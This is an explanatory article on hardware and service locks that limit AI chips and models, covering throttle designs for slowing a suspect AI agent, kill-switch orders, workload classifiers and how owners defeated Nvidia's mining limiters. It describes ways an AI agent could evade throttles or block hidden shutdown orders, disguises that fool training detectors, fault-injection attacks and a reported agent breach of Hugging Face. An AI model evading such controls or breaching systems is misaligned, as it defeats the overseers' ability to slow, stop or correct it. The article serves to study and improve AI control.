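# Locks that limit what AI chips and AI models can do, and how they fail

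## What a capability lock is made of

A capability lock is a mechanism that keeps a chip, an AI model or an online service below its full capability unless an authorised party unlocks it. Intel, for example, already sells server processors with functions that stay off until the customer buys a licence for them. Since 2022, researchers and governments have also become interested in using such locks to control who can train or run powerful AI systems, and on what scale. They have focused mostly on accelerators, which are processors built for AI arithmetic. These are usually data-centre chips related to the graphics cards in gaming PCs.

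A lock built into a processor can limit what the processor does, and it needs little extra circuitry. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated an Nvidia A100 accelerator and restricted parts of its memory system one at a time. Cutting a single well-chosen resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced an AI workload's speed by up to 80%. The extra circuitry came to fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops (one-bit storage cells), which is very little on a modern chip. Ma and Forzani assume that no attacker can alter the circuitry, but most of the difficulty with chip locks is in keeping the limit in place when the chip's owner wants to remove it and can physically tamper with the chip.

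### Four parts

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides a licensing scheme for chips into a licence that states how much work the chip may do, a meter that counts the work, and a throttling action that cuts the chip's power when no valid licence is present. The division comes from a 2024 report by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute.

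A slightly different breakdown also fits locks that are not on chips. Every capability lock has a gate that restricts some resource, such as arithmetic speed, memory or the traffic between chips. On a chip, the gate is the throttle. An authorisation opens the gate, and if the authorisation can run out, the lock also needs a meter. The other parts all rely on the root of trust, a component that none of them checks.

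*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across an accelerator. Each block does a minor but essential job, such as sending packets of data left or right, and that job is the resource. The block also stores a usage allowance, which starts at zero when the power comes on, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its job and the computation around it goes wrong. The licence is the authorisation. The root of trust is a random number generator together with a permanently wired key that the block uses to check licences. One block needs roughly 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100.

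An attacker has to defeat only one of the four parts. Even flawless cryptography in the authorisation does not stop an attacker who can run a workload on circuits that no gate controls, so Petrie wants auditors to check the physical layout for unguarded paths.

### Chip, weights or service

A lock can sit on a chip or in a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A lock on a chip travels with the hardware and can work without a network connection, but an attacker's tools can also work offline. In the weights, a lock can be trained in, as in a password-locked model, which shows an ability only when its prompt contains a secret string. Weights can also be encrypted. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes accelerators that encrypt weights before the weights leave the device, possibly so that only certain other devices can decrypt them.

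The lock can also sit in a service, where the provider keeps the model or the accelerators on its own premises and decides which accounts may use them. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that cloud providers routinely suspend accounts or restrict their share of accelerators. These measures don't affect customers who own their machines or who move to a provider in a more permissive country.

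| Part | In a chip | In model weights | In a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | Speed, memory, links to other chips | A learned ability, or the whole model | A model's answers, or rented accelerators |
| Gate | Throttle circuit | Training that suppresses the ability, or encryption | Account check on the provider's servers |
| Authorisation | Signed licence | Secret string, or decryption key | Login of an approved customer |
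| Root of trust | Start-up code and keys fixed in the silicon | The training itself, or the device holding the key | The provider's machines and staff |

### How a chip checks its instructions

When an accelerator powers up, it loads firmware, the low-level software that controls its hardware. Whoever controls the firmware controls most of what the chip does, including any throttle the firmware operates. The usual protection is secure boot, a start-up check that lets the chip run only firmware signed by its maker. Many personal computers perform the same check.

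That check depends on a digital signature, a mark made with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the mark, but nobody can forge it without the private key. An iPhone checks an app's signature before running it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites the iPhone's barrier against unauthorised apps as one precedent.

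A signature shows who issued a message but not whether the message is new, so an owner could save a valid licence and feed it to the chip again next month. To prevent this, the chip generates a nonce, a number used once, which the next licence must match. A bank's one-time login codes work the same way, so a thief can't reuse yesterday's code. Petrie's blocks would use random 128-bit nonces. Petrie estimates that licensing a million chips for five years would use about 36 trillion of them, and that the chance of a new nonce matching an old one would still be around one in 10^25.

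Some facts, such as the chip's identity or the oldest firmware version it may load, have to persist without power, and the owner must not be able to change them. Makers often record them in fuses, which are bits that can be written once and never reset. Some phones burn a fuse during certain updates and will not start the older software afterwards.

In attestation, the chip uses the same machinery to give outsiders a signed report on its identity, firmware and state. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, by the blockchain research group Flashbots, traces the report back to a key that the maker embeds in the hardware. That key is part of the root of trust, which is central to the start-up firmware check. CNAS notes that many multiplayer video games now rely on a security chip in the player's PC to keep cheats out, and that Google remotely checks its data-centre chips for compromise.

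All of this assumes that the processor carries out its instructions correctly. In a fault injection attack, the attacker physically disturbs the chip, for instance through its supply voltage, so that it makes an error during a security check. Microsoft's Xbox One games console resisted attackers for more than a decade, until the researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed in March 2026 that two precisely timed dips in voltage could disrupt its start-up code. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, called the attack "an impressive feat". It worked even though the code was correct as written. Microsoft cannot repair consoles already sold, because that code is in permanent memory at the root of trust.

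The tools need not cost much. *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of fault injection, puts equipment for disturbing a chip's voltage or clock at $50 to $600, electromagnetic equipment at $4,000 to over $10,000, and lasers at $500 to more than $50,000. More expensive tools are more precise. In the experiments it cites, voltage and clock attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time and laser attacks nearly always, although 1.4% is enough for an attacker who can keep retrying. Laser attacks also require removing the chip's protective package first. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) identifies that sort of preparation as the main reason invasive attacks are slow and expensive.

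### Who might attack

Chip security has mostly protected a device's owner, or the owner's customers, from outsiders. A capability lock has to work against the owner, so much existing protection does not carry over. Many modern processors contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area meant to keep even the machine's operator from reading what runs inside. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) explains that today's versions rely on the manufacturer being honest and on people with physical access choosing not to attack.

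The mildest opponent is an ordinary owner, such as a company that wants to avoid a licence fee or reporting rule. Ansari expects such owners to look for weak firmware checks and mistakes in the licence logic. Signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can largely handle these attacks.

Petrie designs mainly against a secret, non-state project with a billion dollars and hardware expertise that aims to unlock chips in bulk. Ansari considers voltage attacks realistic for such a project, along with attacks that infer secrets from a chip's power use or radio emissions. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for defences against these attacks. Experience with payment terminals suggests that such defences take up a lot of chip area, which makes Petrie's transistor budget look tight.

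A state with physical access to the chips can do even more, and could even rewire individual circuits with a focused ion beam. Ansari considers this too laborious to repeat across thousands of chips and worries more about a backdoor planted in the design or at the factory, which every chip in a production run would then carry. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) raises a similar concern that an untrusted manufacturer could compromise the root of trust in processors assembled from several smaller chips.

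The fourth opponent is the AI system running on the chip. Ma and Forzani consider an AI agent that can execute code on the host computer and rewrite the programs that run on the accelerator. Such an agent can't physically tamper with the chip, but it runs in the same software environment as most of the safeguards and may have broad permissions because it needs them to be useful. They propose putting the throttle where no software can access it. This deals with an agent acting alone, but they also consider an AI working with a human, who may have physical access to the chip.

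Whether an attacker minds being caught matters as much as its resources. CNAS uses this to distinguish minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A state that wants to cheat secretly on a treaty it has signed belongs in the covert group, and a chip that shows visible damage after tampering may be enough to deter it if inspectors visit. If the state left the treaty, it would no longer care about the damage, and the lock would have to stop it without the help of deterrence.

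### Breaks that spread and breaks that do not

In *Class Breaks*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2016) uses the term "class break" for a failure in which one design flaw opens every lock of the same kind. For example, one person may find a flaw in an electronic hotel lock that lets them make a card for every door, and can then publish the software. Picking mechanical locks, by contrast, takes skill and time for each door.

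How easily an attack spreads often matters more for a capability lock than whether the attack is possible at all. The Xbox One attack works on the original console, but someone has to open each machine and wire it up. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes the attack as impractical for widespread use. If owners could exploit a flaw in a licence check with a downloaded file, every chip of that model would be unlocked within days, and owners wouldn't need the original attacker's skill.

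Petrie's design tries to make attacks laborious. It is meant to stop unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, and Petrie accepts that somebody may unlock a few. Even with only a thousand blocks on each chip, 10,000 chips would contain ten million separate circuits, and the attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic beside them. Nobody has built such a chip and attacked it, so it is unknown how laborious this would be.

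The labour needed to break each chip is a weaker defence than it looks when one break yields something that can be copied, or when the attacker needs only a few broken chips. If many chips share a secret, extracting it from one chip unlocks them all, and a thief who steals the authoriser's private key can issue unlimited licences without touching any hardware. As an example of the second case, O'Gara and colleagues describe a lock that limits how many accelerators can work together. A handful of compromised devices could pass data between clusters that are supposed to be separate, even if the remaining thousands stayed locked.

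### Where the proposals came from, and how ready they are

The proposals for AI chips grew out of American export controls. In October 2022 and again in October 2023, the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. But sales rules cannot control a chip after a middleman resells it, and smuggling was under way by January 2024, when CNAS published its report arguing for moving enforcement onto the chip. That year, the RAND report described chip licences, and Petrie worked out a version, offline licensing, that could reach existing accelerators as a firmware update. Under offline licensing, a chip slows or stops when its licence runs out. In December, CNAS (2024) called for research funding and for exempting chips with approved security features from new export restrictions.

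CNAS said in January 2024 that much of the functionality these locks require was already widespread on commercial chips. Two years later, Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware into four tiers of readiness, and most of the on-chip locks were in the lower two.

| Tier | Meaning | Mechanisms that restrict use or support a lock |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud access control; export controls; licensing based on reporting |
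| Near-term | Needs engineering, no basic research | Location checks in software; attestation on today's commercial chips |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, no working prototype | Hardware off-switches; on-chip metering; remote disablement; hardware-enforced licensing |
| Speculative | Concept only | On-chip limits on networking; training runs that several parties must jointly approve |

The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because they assess different things. The components do exist. The H100 has secure boot and counters that record arithmetic and memory traffic. But its designers meant the counters for debugging, and O'Gara and colleagues note that users can reset such counters, so they can't serve as meters when the owner doesn't cooperate. CNAS itself warned that commercial versions of these features are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the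 hardware. The ratings are also one researcher's reading of the published literature, and Ansari acknowledges that secret work at chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further along.

CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to finish development. Ansari's timeline adds four years for the new chips to spread widely enough to matter. On those figures, if work began at the end of 2026, the chips would be widespread enough between 2032 and 2034.

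## Slowing a processor on command

A chipmaker can cap an accelerator's speed permanently before selling it, but then nobody can run the most demanding AI on it. A throttle that stays off in normal use avoids that problem, provided someone can turn it on while the chip is working. Ma and Forzani published the most detailed design for one in July 2026 with Lauren Malek and David Wentzlaff, also of Princeton University. It is intended for cases where an AI agent has started to behave suspiciously but its operators can't yet tell whether it is dangerous. Shutting the chip down would stop every other program on it, possibly over a false alarm. The researchers wanted operators to be able to adjust the severity of the response to the strength of the evidence.

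### What limits a language model's speed

An accelerator can do arithmetic much faster than it can fetch data, so its designers give it several layers of memory, called the memory hierarchy. Each of the chip's cores has a small, very fast store called shared memory. All the cores use one larger store, the L2 cache, which they reach through an on-chip network called the interconnect. The model's weights sit in DRAM, separate memory chips beside the processor, which hold far more data but take the longest to reach.

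The effect of a slower memory system depends on what the model is doing. *GreenLLM* (Liu, Zapater and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into two phases. In prefill the model reads the whole prompt at once, and in decode it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Prefill may process thousands of tokens together, so the chip uses each weight it fetches for many calculations. In decode the chip has to fetch the weights again for every new token, and it does very few calculations with each one.

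Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) give figures for Nvidia's H200 in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*. The H200 can do 989 trillion operations a second and read 4.8 trillion bytes a second from memory, so it must do about 206 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. Decode for a single user does about one useful operation per byte. The arithmetic units are therefore idle most of the time, and slowing them barely slows decode, so a throttle meant to slow an AI's writing has to act on the memory system.

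### Four throttles

Ma and Forzani compared ten possible throttles and designed four of them in detail. They based each of the four on a mechanism that processors already use for another purpose, so that chipmakers could add and check the throttle cheaply.

**Cache size.** The L2 cache is divided into many sets of 16 slots, called "ways". Each memory address belongs to one set, and its data can go into any way in that set. The throttle uses a mask to close some of the ways to new data, leaving only 2 of the 16 open at its deepest setting. Data already in a closed way remain readable, so the chip doesn't have to empty its cache, but the throttle takes full effect only once the program has moved on to other data. Intel uses a similar mask to stop one program from crowding another out of a processor's cache. The Princeton team also tried closing whole sets, but this changed which addresses competed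 for the same slots, and speed no longer fell steadily as the cache shrank.

The hardware cost is easy to work out. The simulated chip's L2 cache has 40 separate banks, and each bank stores a 16-bit mask for each of eight throttle settings:

flip-flops = ways × settings × banks = 16 × 8 × 40 = 5,120

The paper describes the 5,120 flip-flops as "per level", but the formula already multiplies by the eight levels, so each level has 640.

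**Cache delay.** A circuit between the interconnect and each L2 bank holds every incoming request for a chosen number of cycles, up to 1,600, before the cache can respond. Each bank needs an 11-bit counter and a 256-bit buffer, for a total of 10,680 flip-flops across the chip. The buffer has room for only one request. If the circuit holds one at a time, others must queue behind it, so the throttle would reduce the cache's throughput as well as delay each request. Delaying many requests at once would take more than 10,680 flip-flops.

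**Cache responses.** A counter issues one credit every few cycles, and a cache bank must use a credit each time it sends data back to the cores. If the longest interval between credits is eight cycles, the circuit needs 10,400 flip-flops, nearly all of them for the buffer that holds data until the next credit.

**Shared-memory ports.** This throttle works inside the cores. Shared memory has 32 banks that can normally all respond in the same cycle. The throttle merges their ports into groups and lets only one bank per group respond in each cycle, which leaves four active banks at the deepest setting. It needs no extra flip-flops because it reuses the core's existing signals. *The AI Kill Switch* (Malek, 2026) designs and evaluates it as a circuit description, which is a step closer to manufacture than a performance simulation. The throttle could also slow some cores and leave the rest at full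 speed.

### What the simulated chip lost

The team ran its tests in Accel-Sim, a program that models an accelerator cycle by cycle, with settings that resemble an Nvidia A100. The workloads were matrix multiplications, which take up most of the time in inference (running a trained model), in sizes taken from the language models DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. The main results use one multiplication typical of prefill and one typical of decode with 128 requests served together. The losses below are for cutting the resource to an eighth or making the delay eight times as long.

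| Throttle | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 cache size | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| L2 cache delay | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| L2 cache responses | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Shared-memory ports | 63% | 17% | None |
| Interconnect clock | 87% | 59% | Not designed |
| L2 clock | 70% | 30% | Not designed |
| DRAM clock | 60% | 68% | Not designed |

A cache that is too small slows prefill but barely affects decode, because prefill uses the same data over and over while decode reuses little. The delay slows decode more than prefill, because a core in decode has few other calculations to switch to while it waits for data. The 87% loss from slowing the interconnect is almost exactly proportional, since a chip running at an eighth of its speed would lose 87.5%.

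Each of the two strongest cache throttles barely slows one phase, so choosing the wrong one would achieve little. Suppose an agent spends 10% of its time in prefill and 90% in decode. Shrinking the cache makes prefill take five times as long but barely slows decode, so the whole task takes about 1.43 times as long. The delay throttle would make the same task take about 4.6 times as long.

The delay may work less well on agents with long working histories, however. During decode, the model also reads stored data about all the earlier text, a step called attention. Cache delay slowed attention far less than it slowed the matrix multiplications. This made little difference in the study because attention took up a small share of the time, but the simulated histories averaged only about 2,000 tokens and never passed 4,096. Attention takes longer as the history grows. Slowing an agent with a history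 many times that length might also require throttling DRAM, since DRAM traffic limits attention.

Ma and Forzani also ran six ordinary graphics-processor programs, from fields such as scientific computing and graphics, to see how the throttles would affect other users of the chip. The three L2 throttles slowed these programs much less than they slowed the language model. So did the shared-memory throttle, except on one physics-style simulation that depends on shared memory. Switching off cores slowed nearly everything. Six programs is a small sample, and scientific software built on large matrix multiplications would presumably slow down as much as prefill does.

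The throttles switch in a single cycle, but the chip's speed takes longer to settle. In prefill it took about 5,000 cycles with the shared-memory throttle, up to 7,000 with rationed responses and about 80,000 with the smaller cache, where old data linger. The paper converts 80,000 cycles to about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's clock speed of 1,410 MHz they take 57 microseconds (80,000 ÷ 1.41 billion), so the throttle settles nearly a thousand times faster than the paper's figure. There is no settling time for the delay throttle in decode, the combination that matters most for slowing an agent. The cores kept issuing instructions at a similar rate after the cut, and the lost time showed up only as a long tail at the end of the run.

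A bigger uncertainty is how well the simulation predicts the performance of a working server. The team estimated whole-model performance by adding up the simulated times of the main operations, and found much the same pattern as in the single multiplications. They left out the gaps between operations, which they assumed are short in commercial systems. But Ma and colleagues found that a real H200 was idle more than half the time during short decode runs, because their software was slow to issue the next operation. On a server like that, a throttle that halved the speed of each operation might have almost no effect, because the operations would run into time when the chip would otherwise be idle. Cutting the speed by 80% would still slow the server considerably.

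### Two throttles at once

Using two throttles together can cover both phases, and it might also allow shallower cuts. To measure how pairs interact, Ma and Forzani set each throttle so that it roughly halved the speed on its own, then applied two at a time and calculated a score:

score = log [ (P_ab × P_base) ÷ (P_a × P_b) ]

P_base is the result without throttling, P_a and P_b are the results with one throttle each, and P_ab is the result with both. If the throttles act independently, two that each halve the speed leave a quarter of it together, and the score is zero. The paper says that P stands for performance and that a positive score means the pair does more damage than expected, but the published signs make sense only if P is the running time. If the same two throttles together cut speed to a tenth, the bracket calculated from speeds is 0.1 × 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4, and its logarithm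 is negative. Calculated from running times, it is 10 × 1 ÷ (2 × 2) = 2.5, and its logarithm is positive.

Most pairs of throttles slowed the chip less than two independent throttles would, because once one shortage holds up the whole computation, a second adds little delay. A few pairs slowed it more. In prefill, a smaller cache sends more requests to DRAM, so slowing DRAM as well had a disproportionate effect. In decode, a slower DRAM clock and a narrower connection to DRAM also had a disproportionate effect together, because both reduce the flow of weights into the chip.

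### Slower clocks, power limits and shutdown

Accelerators can already change their clock speeds while running. Ma and Forzani accept this as a coarser alternative to their own throttles, but set it aside mainly because it also slows other programs. A more basic problem, shown by measurements on real chips, is that slowing the wrong clock barely affects decode.

Ma and colleagues in Erlangen reduced the H200's core clock from 1,980 to 780 MHz, a cut of 61%, while its memory stayed at full speed. For answers of about 1,000 tokens, decode usually slowed by 1% or less. They also limited the chip's power, at settings from 700 watts down to 280, but speed changed by less than 3% in most decode tests because the chip was drawing little more than 280 watts. Only large batches with long answers drew enough power to be limited, and they lost up to 44% of their speed. Part of decode's tolerance of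 these limits came from gaps between operations, so it would slow more with better-tuned software.

A power limit does slow heavy matrix arithmetic. In *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), a matrix benchmark on the H100 and H200 used all the power each limit allowed and ran much faster at 400 watts than at 200. So an order to cut power could slow the reading of long prompts, and probably training, while an agent kept writing at nearly normal speed.

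Most other recent work on run-time throttling aims to save energy. Liu and colleagues built GreenLLM, which checks a model's output rate every 20 milliseconds and adjusts the core clock in steps of 15 MHz. On A100s it used up to 34% less energy without reducing throughput. *DualScale* (2026) sets separate clock speeds for the accelerators doing prefill and those doing decode, and changes them within fractions of a second.

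*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a field trial that is the closest thing to throttling on an outsider's command. For five days, Britain's National Grid and an American research institute sent power-reduction requests, some without warning, to a cluster of 96 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra accelerators in London. After one surprise request, the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. It met every target in the trial by slowing or delaying low-priority jobs while important ones ran at nearly full speed. That suits an electricity grid, but as a safety measure it would fail if the owner had marked the dangerous job as important. The owner also ran the software voluntarily, and an administrator can reverse clock and power settings with ordinary commands.

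Full shutdown avoids these questions about clocks and workloads, and it stops the AI entirely. Ma and Forzani object that it disrupts everyone else using the chip and creates a single point of failure. But a throttled agent keeps working. At a fifth of its normal speed, an attack that would have taken one hour takes five, which helps only if somebody uses the extra four hours to respond. A slower model may also be just as capable, as a later section discusses.

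The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. Congress in July, would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their models. It would also direct the government to consider requiring milder steps, including slowing a model's output or reducing its share of computing power. A company could do all of this on its own servers, without new circuits in the chips.

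### Whether the throttle can be bypassed

Ma and Forzani call their throttles physical caps that "software optimization cannot circumvent". This claim depends on their assumptions that nobody can alter the circuits and that no software can reach the throttle.

The assumption about circuits is easier to doubt. An early, undated post on haiyuem, the website of the study's lead author, says it is nearly impossible for malicious individuals to alter hardware. Attackers may not need to alter it, since the voltage attack on the Xbox One worked without changing any circuits. A throttle with eight settings needs only three bits to select one. If one register supplies those bits to all 40 cache banks, an attacker who could force it back to "off" would restore full speed without touching the banks. The design would need protection against such faults, which the flip-flop counts don't include.

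Keeping software away from the controls is more convincing, but software can still change the work it gives the chip. Ma and Forzani argue that an AI would gain little by rewriting its low-level routines to suit a throttled chip, because the routines they simulated already adapt to the hardware and the throttled resource would remain the bottleneck. They didn't test this by optimising routines for a throttled chip.

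There is some reason to expect larger gains. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports that, in an official contest, an AI-generated version of a routine used in many large language models ran 1.71 times as fast as the version in an established software library. The test used no throttle, and the routine was different from those in the Princeton study. An improvement that helps throttled and unthrottled chips equally would leave the percentage loss unchanged. But it would make it harder to hold a model below a fixed speed, since a chip cut to half speed would return to about 86% of its original speed.

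The study's results also suggest a way to weaken the delay throttle. The team varied the number of rows in the matrix, which in decode is the number of requests the chip handles together. Delay worked well on small batches and lost its effect on large ones, while the other three throttles did the opposite. The crossover came between 512 and 1,024 rows. An operator facing only the delay throttle could therefore recover much of the chip's total output by combining more requests. This wouldn't help one agent with one urgent task, but it could help a thousand copies working in parallel. Applying several throttles together would prevent this workaround but disrupt other programs more.

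A throttle also acts only on the chip that contains it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers and can't be shut down at a single point. No accelerator has the throttle yet, and even if some did, an agent with access to other machines could move its work to accelerators without it.

### Who or what gives the order

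Ma and Forzani leave detecting misbehaviour to others, but they suggest two ways to trigger the throttle. The chip could judge the model's behaviour itself, which would require a much better understanding of what goes on inside models. Or a trusted authority could send the chip an order, and the chip would check that it was genuine.

Forzani (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, built a receiver for outside orders and tested it on two GPU designs. Each order is a 64-byte encrypted message with a counter that stops anyone from reusing an old message. A circuit monitors data on its way to memory and picks out the message without the operating system or the AI seeing it. Checking the message takes about 1,376 cycles, or roughly a microsecond at the A100's clock speed.

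Delivering the order was harder. Forzani hid it in ordinary-looking sentences so that the AI wouldn't recognise and block it. A language model on the chip has to process these sentences to recover the order. But statistical analysis could pick out the sentences as unusual, and the decoding step looked different from normal inference. An AI or owner that spotted the message could block it, and a chip that never receives the order stays at full speed. With a licence that expires, blocking messages leaves the chip slow instead.

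Even if a command to slow a chip always arrived, somebody would have to notice a problem before sending it. Automated classifiers can tell AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, according to research that Ansari reviews, but only where the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested them against workloads designed to evade detection. They also detect only that a chip is training an AI, which is much easier than detecting that an AI is misbehaving.

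Axios describes how two leading companies approached the harder task in September 2026. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring missed half of the attacks on all ten tries and caught only 8 on all ten. At OpenAI, an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and, when something looks dangerous, alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI introduced the system after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and says the system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach.

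Half an hour is about 30 million times the cache-size throttle's settling time. A government order would probably take longer than that. Under the U.S. Congress bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that a serious incident had already occurred.

Throttling could be most useful during that half hour. If the alert automatically slowed the suspected agent by 80%, the agent would do six minutes' worth of work instead of thirty while staff investigated. With a false alarm, the company would lose at most 24 minutes of computing on the affected chips, so it could throttle on weaker evidence than it would need for a shutdown. Throttling would not have slowed the 20 simulated attacks that Anthropic's monitoring never caught, because no alert would have triggered it.

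## Nvidia's two mining limiters and how owners removed them

The Princeton throttles exist only in simulations and circuit descriptions, but in 2021 Nvidia sold cards with two kinds of working throttle to the public. Miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up gaming graphics cards, and Nvidia wanted to sell to miners and gamers separately. Lite Hash Rate slowed mining on gaming cards without slowing other programs. The CMP 170HX was a card for miners that was good at mining, but Nvidia deliberately limited its performance on almost everything else. Owners have since removed most of each limit.

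### A limiter that had to recognise mining

A mining program repeats one kind of calculation, called a hash, and miners measure its speed in hashes per second. Lite Hash Rate monitored the card for signs of Ethereum mining and roughly halved the hash rate when it detected them. Only Nvidia was supposed to be able to lift the limit, through the driver, the software that connects the card to the operating system.

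Nvidia soon lifted the first limiter by accident. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that the company published the wrong driver, which let the cards mine at full speed, and then quickly withdrew it. By then some owners had copies of the driver. Nvidia wrote an updated limiter and, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*, put it on every card in the RTX 30 series except the RTX 3090.

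In August 2021 NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, announced a way to restore cards to 70% of their full mining speed. PC Gamer credits a rival program, NBMiner, with the same step. For months afterwards, miners could use the rest of a card's power only by mining a second currency at the same time. Then in May 2022 NiceHash reached 100% on most of the cards. The website Benchmark.pl checked this on an RTX 3080 Ti and measured 117 million hashes a second, compared with 85 to 88 million before. PC Gamer reported that NiceHash soon reached 90% on two newer cards, which had a third version of the limiter.

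These unlocks worked only for Ethereum's mining algorithm, the 90% version ran only on Windows, and a few RTX 3060 owners saw no improvement. The updated limiter reduced mining for about a year before it failed completely. That covered much of the period in which Nvidia needed it, because Ethereum abandoned mining in September 2022.

NiceHash kept its method secret. Owners installed new mining software and left the card unchanged, so the limiter had presumably stopped detecting the work as mining. Nvidia had assumed that mining programs would remain recognisable. A lock of this kind has to distinguish permitted programs from forbidden ones, and the owner controls how a program looks to the lock. Miners could also see their hash rate after every change, so they knew at once whether it had worked. Nvidia couldn't simply make the limiter stricter, because it would then have slowed down games.

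### Recognising AI training

A throttle meant to slow AI training but not other work would face the same problem. The 95% accuracy that Ansari cites for workload classifiers probably comes from a 2022 study described in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). The test was easier than the figure suggests, because the classifiers only had to identify which of ten model architectures each AI job used. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that the results may not carry over to the largest AI systems, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists resistance to deliberate evasion as unsolved.

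Two teams have now run the tests against evasion that Ansari found missing. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine models of chip. Over five rounds, they invented 20 families of disguise for training and retrained the classifier to catch them. Some disguises made training imitate cryptocurrency mining, and others mixed it with ordinary inference.

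The classifier was right 98.2% of the time overall. To test it on new tricks, the researchers held back one family of tricks at a time and trained it on the rest. Its accuracy on the held-back families averaged 92.2%. When training ran across several chips, it caught at least 99.6% of cases, because the chips have to exchange data in ways that are hard to hide. It did worst against an evader who had a copy of the previous classifier and could train whenever that copy didn't detect the training. This evader escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After retraining, the classifier caught between 43% and 87% of disguises of this kind that it hadn't seen before.

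Rahman and Tajdari assume that the owner can't forge the readings, which normally pass through software that the owner controls. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) bypassed that software by clamping a current sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work, with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data. Training stands out mainly because the power draw dips when the model's weights are periodically updated.

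They then tried four disguises, testing the classifier on each one after leaving it out of the training data. The classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth, diluted LoRA, between 48% and 88% of the time. LoRA trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, and the diluted version hides brief training updates among long stretches of inference. An extra rule that searches for the dip in power raised detection to at least 98%, but the researchers designed that rule with diluted LoRA in mind, so the result doesn't show how well it would catch a new disguise. They also tested only one chip. A follow-up, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), uses continuous recordings instead, 23.4 hours in all, because an owner might hide a short burst of training in hours of declared work.

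Training looks harder to disguise than mining was. NiceHash's users eventually mined at full speed, but the four disguises on the H200 reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. A classifier therefore slows evaders down, much as a throttle would, even when it fails to detect the disguised training. Diluted LoRA is also better suited to adapting an existing model than to building a new one.

False alarms are a bigger problem for a lock than for an inspector. Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier mistook other work for training about 3% of the time. On 10,000 chips doing permitted work, that would be about 300 wrongly flagged at any moment. An inspector could look into repeated alarms, whereas an automatic throttle would already have slowed those customers down. Evaders could also tell from the throttle whether their disguise was working, as miners could from the hash rate, but they would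 get no such feedback from a classifier that reports only to a regulator.

### A mining card with an A100 inside

Nvidia made the CMP 170HX from the GA100, the chip used in the A100 accelerator, and cut back the resources that mining doesn't use. Ethereum mining needs fast memory and whole-number arithmetic, so the card kept a memory speed of about 1,500 gigabytes a second, close to the A100's, but lost most of its ability to calculate with fractions. This limit worked without detecting what the card was running.

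*All GB/s without FLOPS*, a hobbyist's detailed review, measured the card at 0.39 trillion operations a second in single precision (arithmetic on 32-bit numbers), less than a graphics card from 15 years earlier. It also reports that programs could use only 8 GB of memory, or 10 GB on a second version, that data moved between the card and its host computer at less than 1 GB a second, and that Nvidia disabled NVLink, its fast connection between cards. Ernicke, in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU*, adds that only 70 of the chip's 128 compute units (the "cores" of the previous section) were active, compared with 108 on an A100. Tyson (2021), in *Nvidia CMP 170HX cryptomining flagship listed at US$4,500*, reports that a shop listed the card at $4,500 in October 2021.

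Nvidia used fuses to set many of these limits. Kate (2026), in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*, counts almost 20 products that Nvidia made from the GA100 in this way. If a few of a chip's compute units don't work, the chipmaker can turn them off and sell the chip as a cheaper model. It can also turn off working parts so that a cheap product doesn't compete with an expensive one. Ernicke points out that nobody outside Nvidia can tell for certain which reason applied to a given card.

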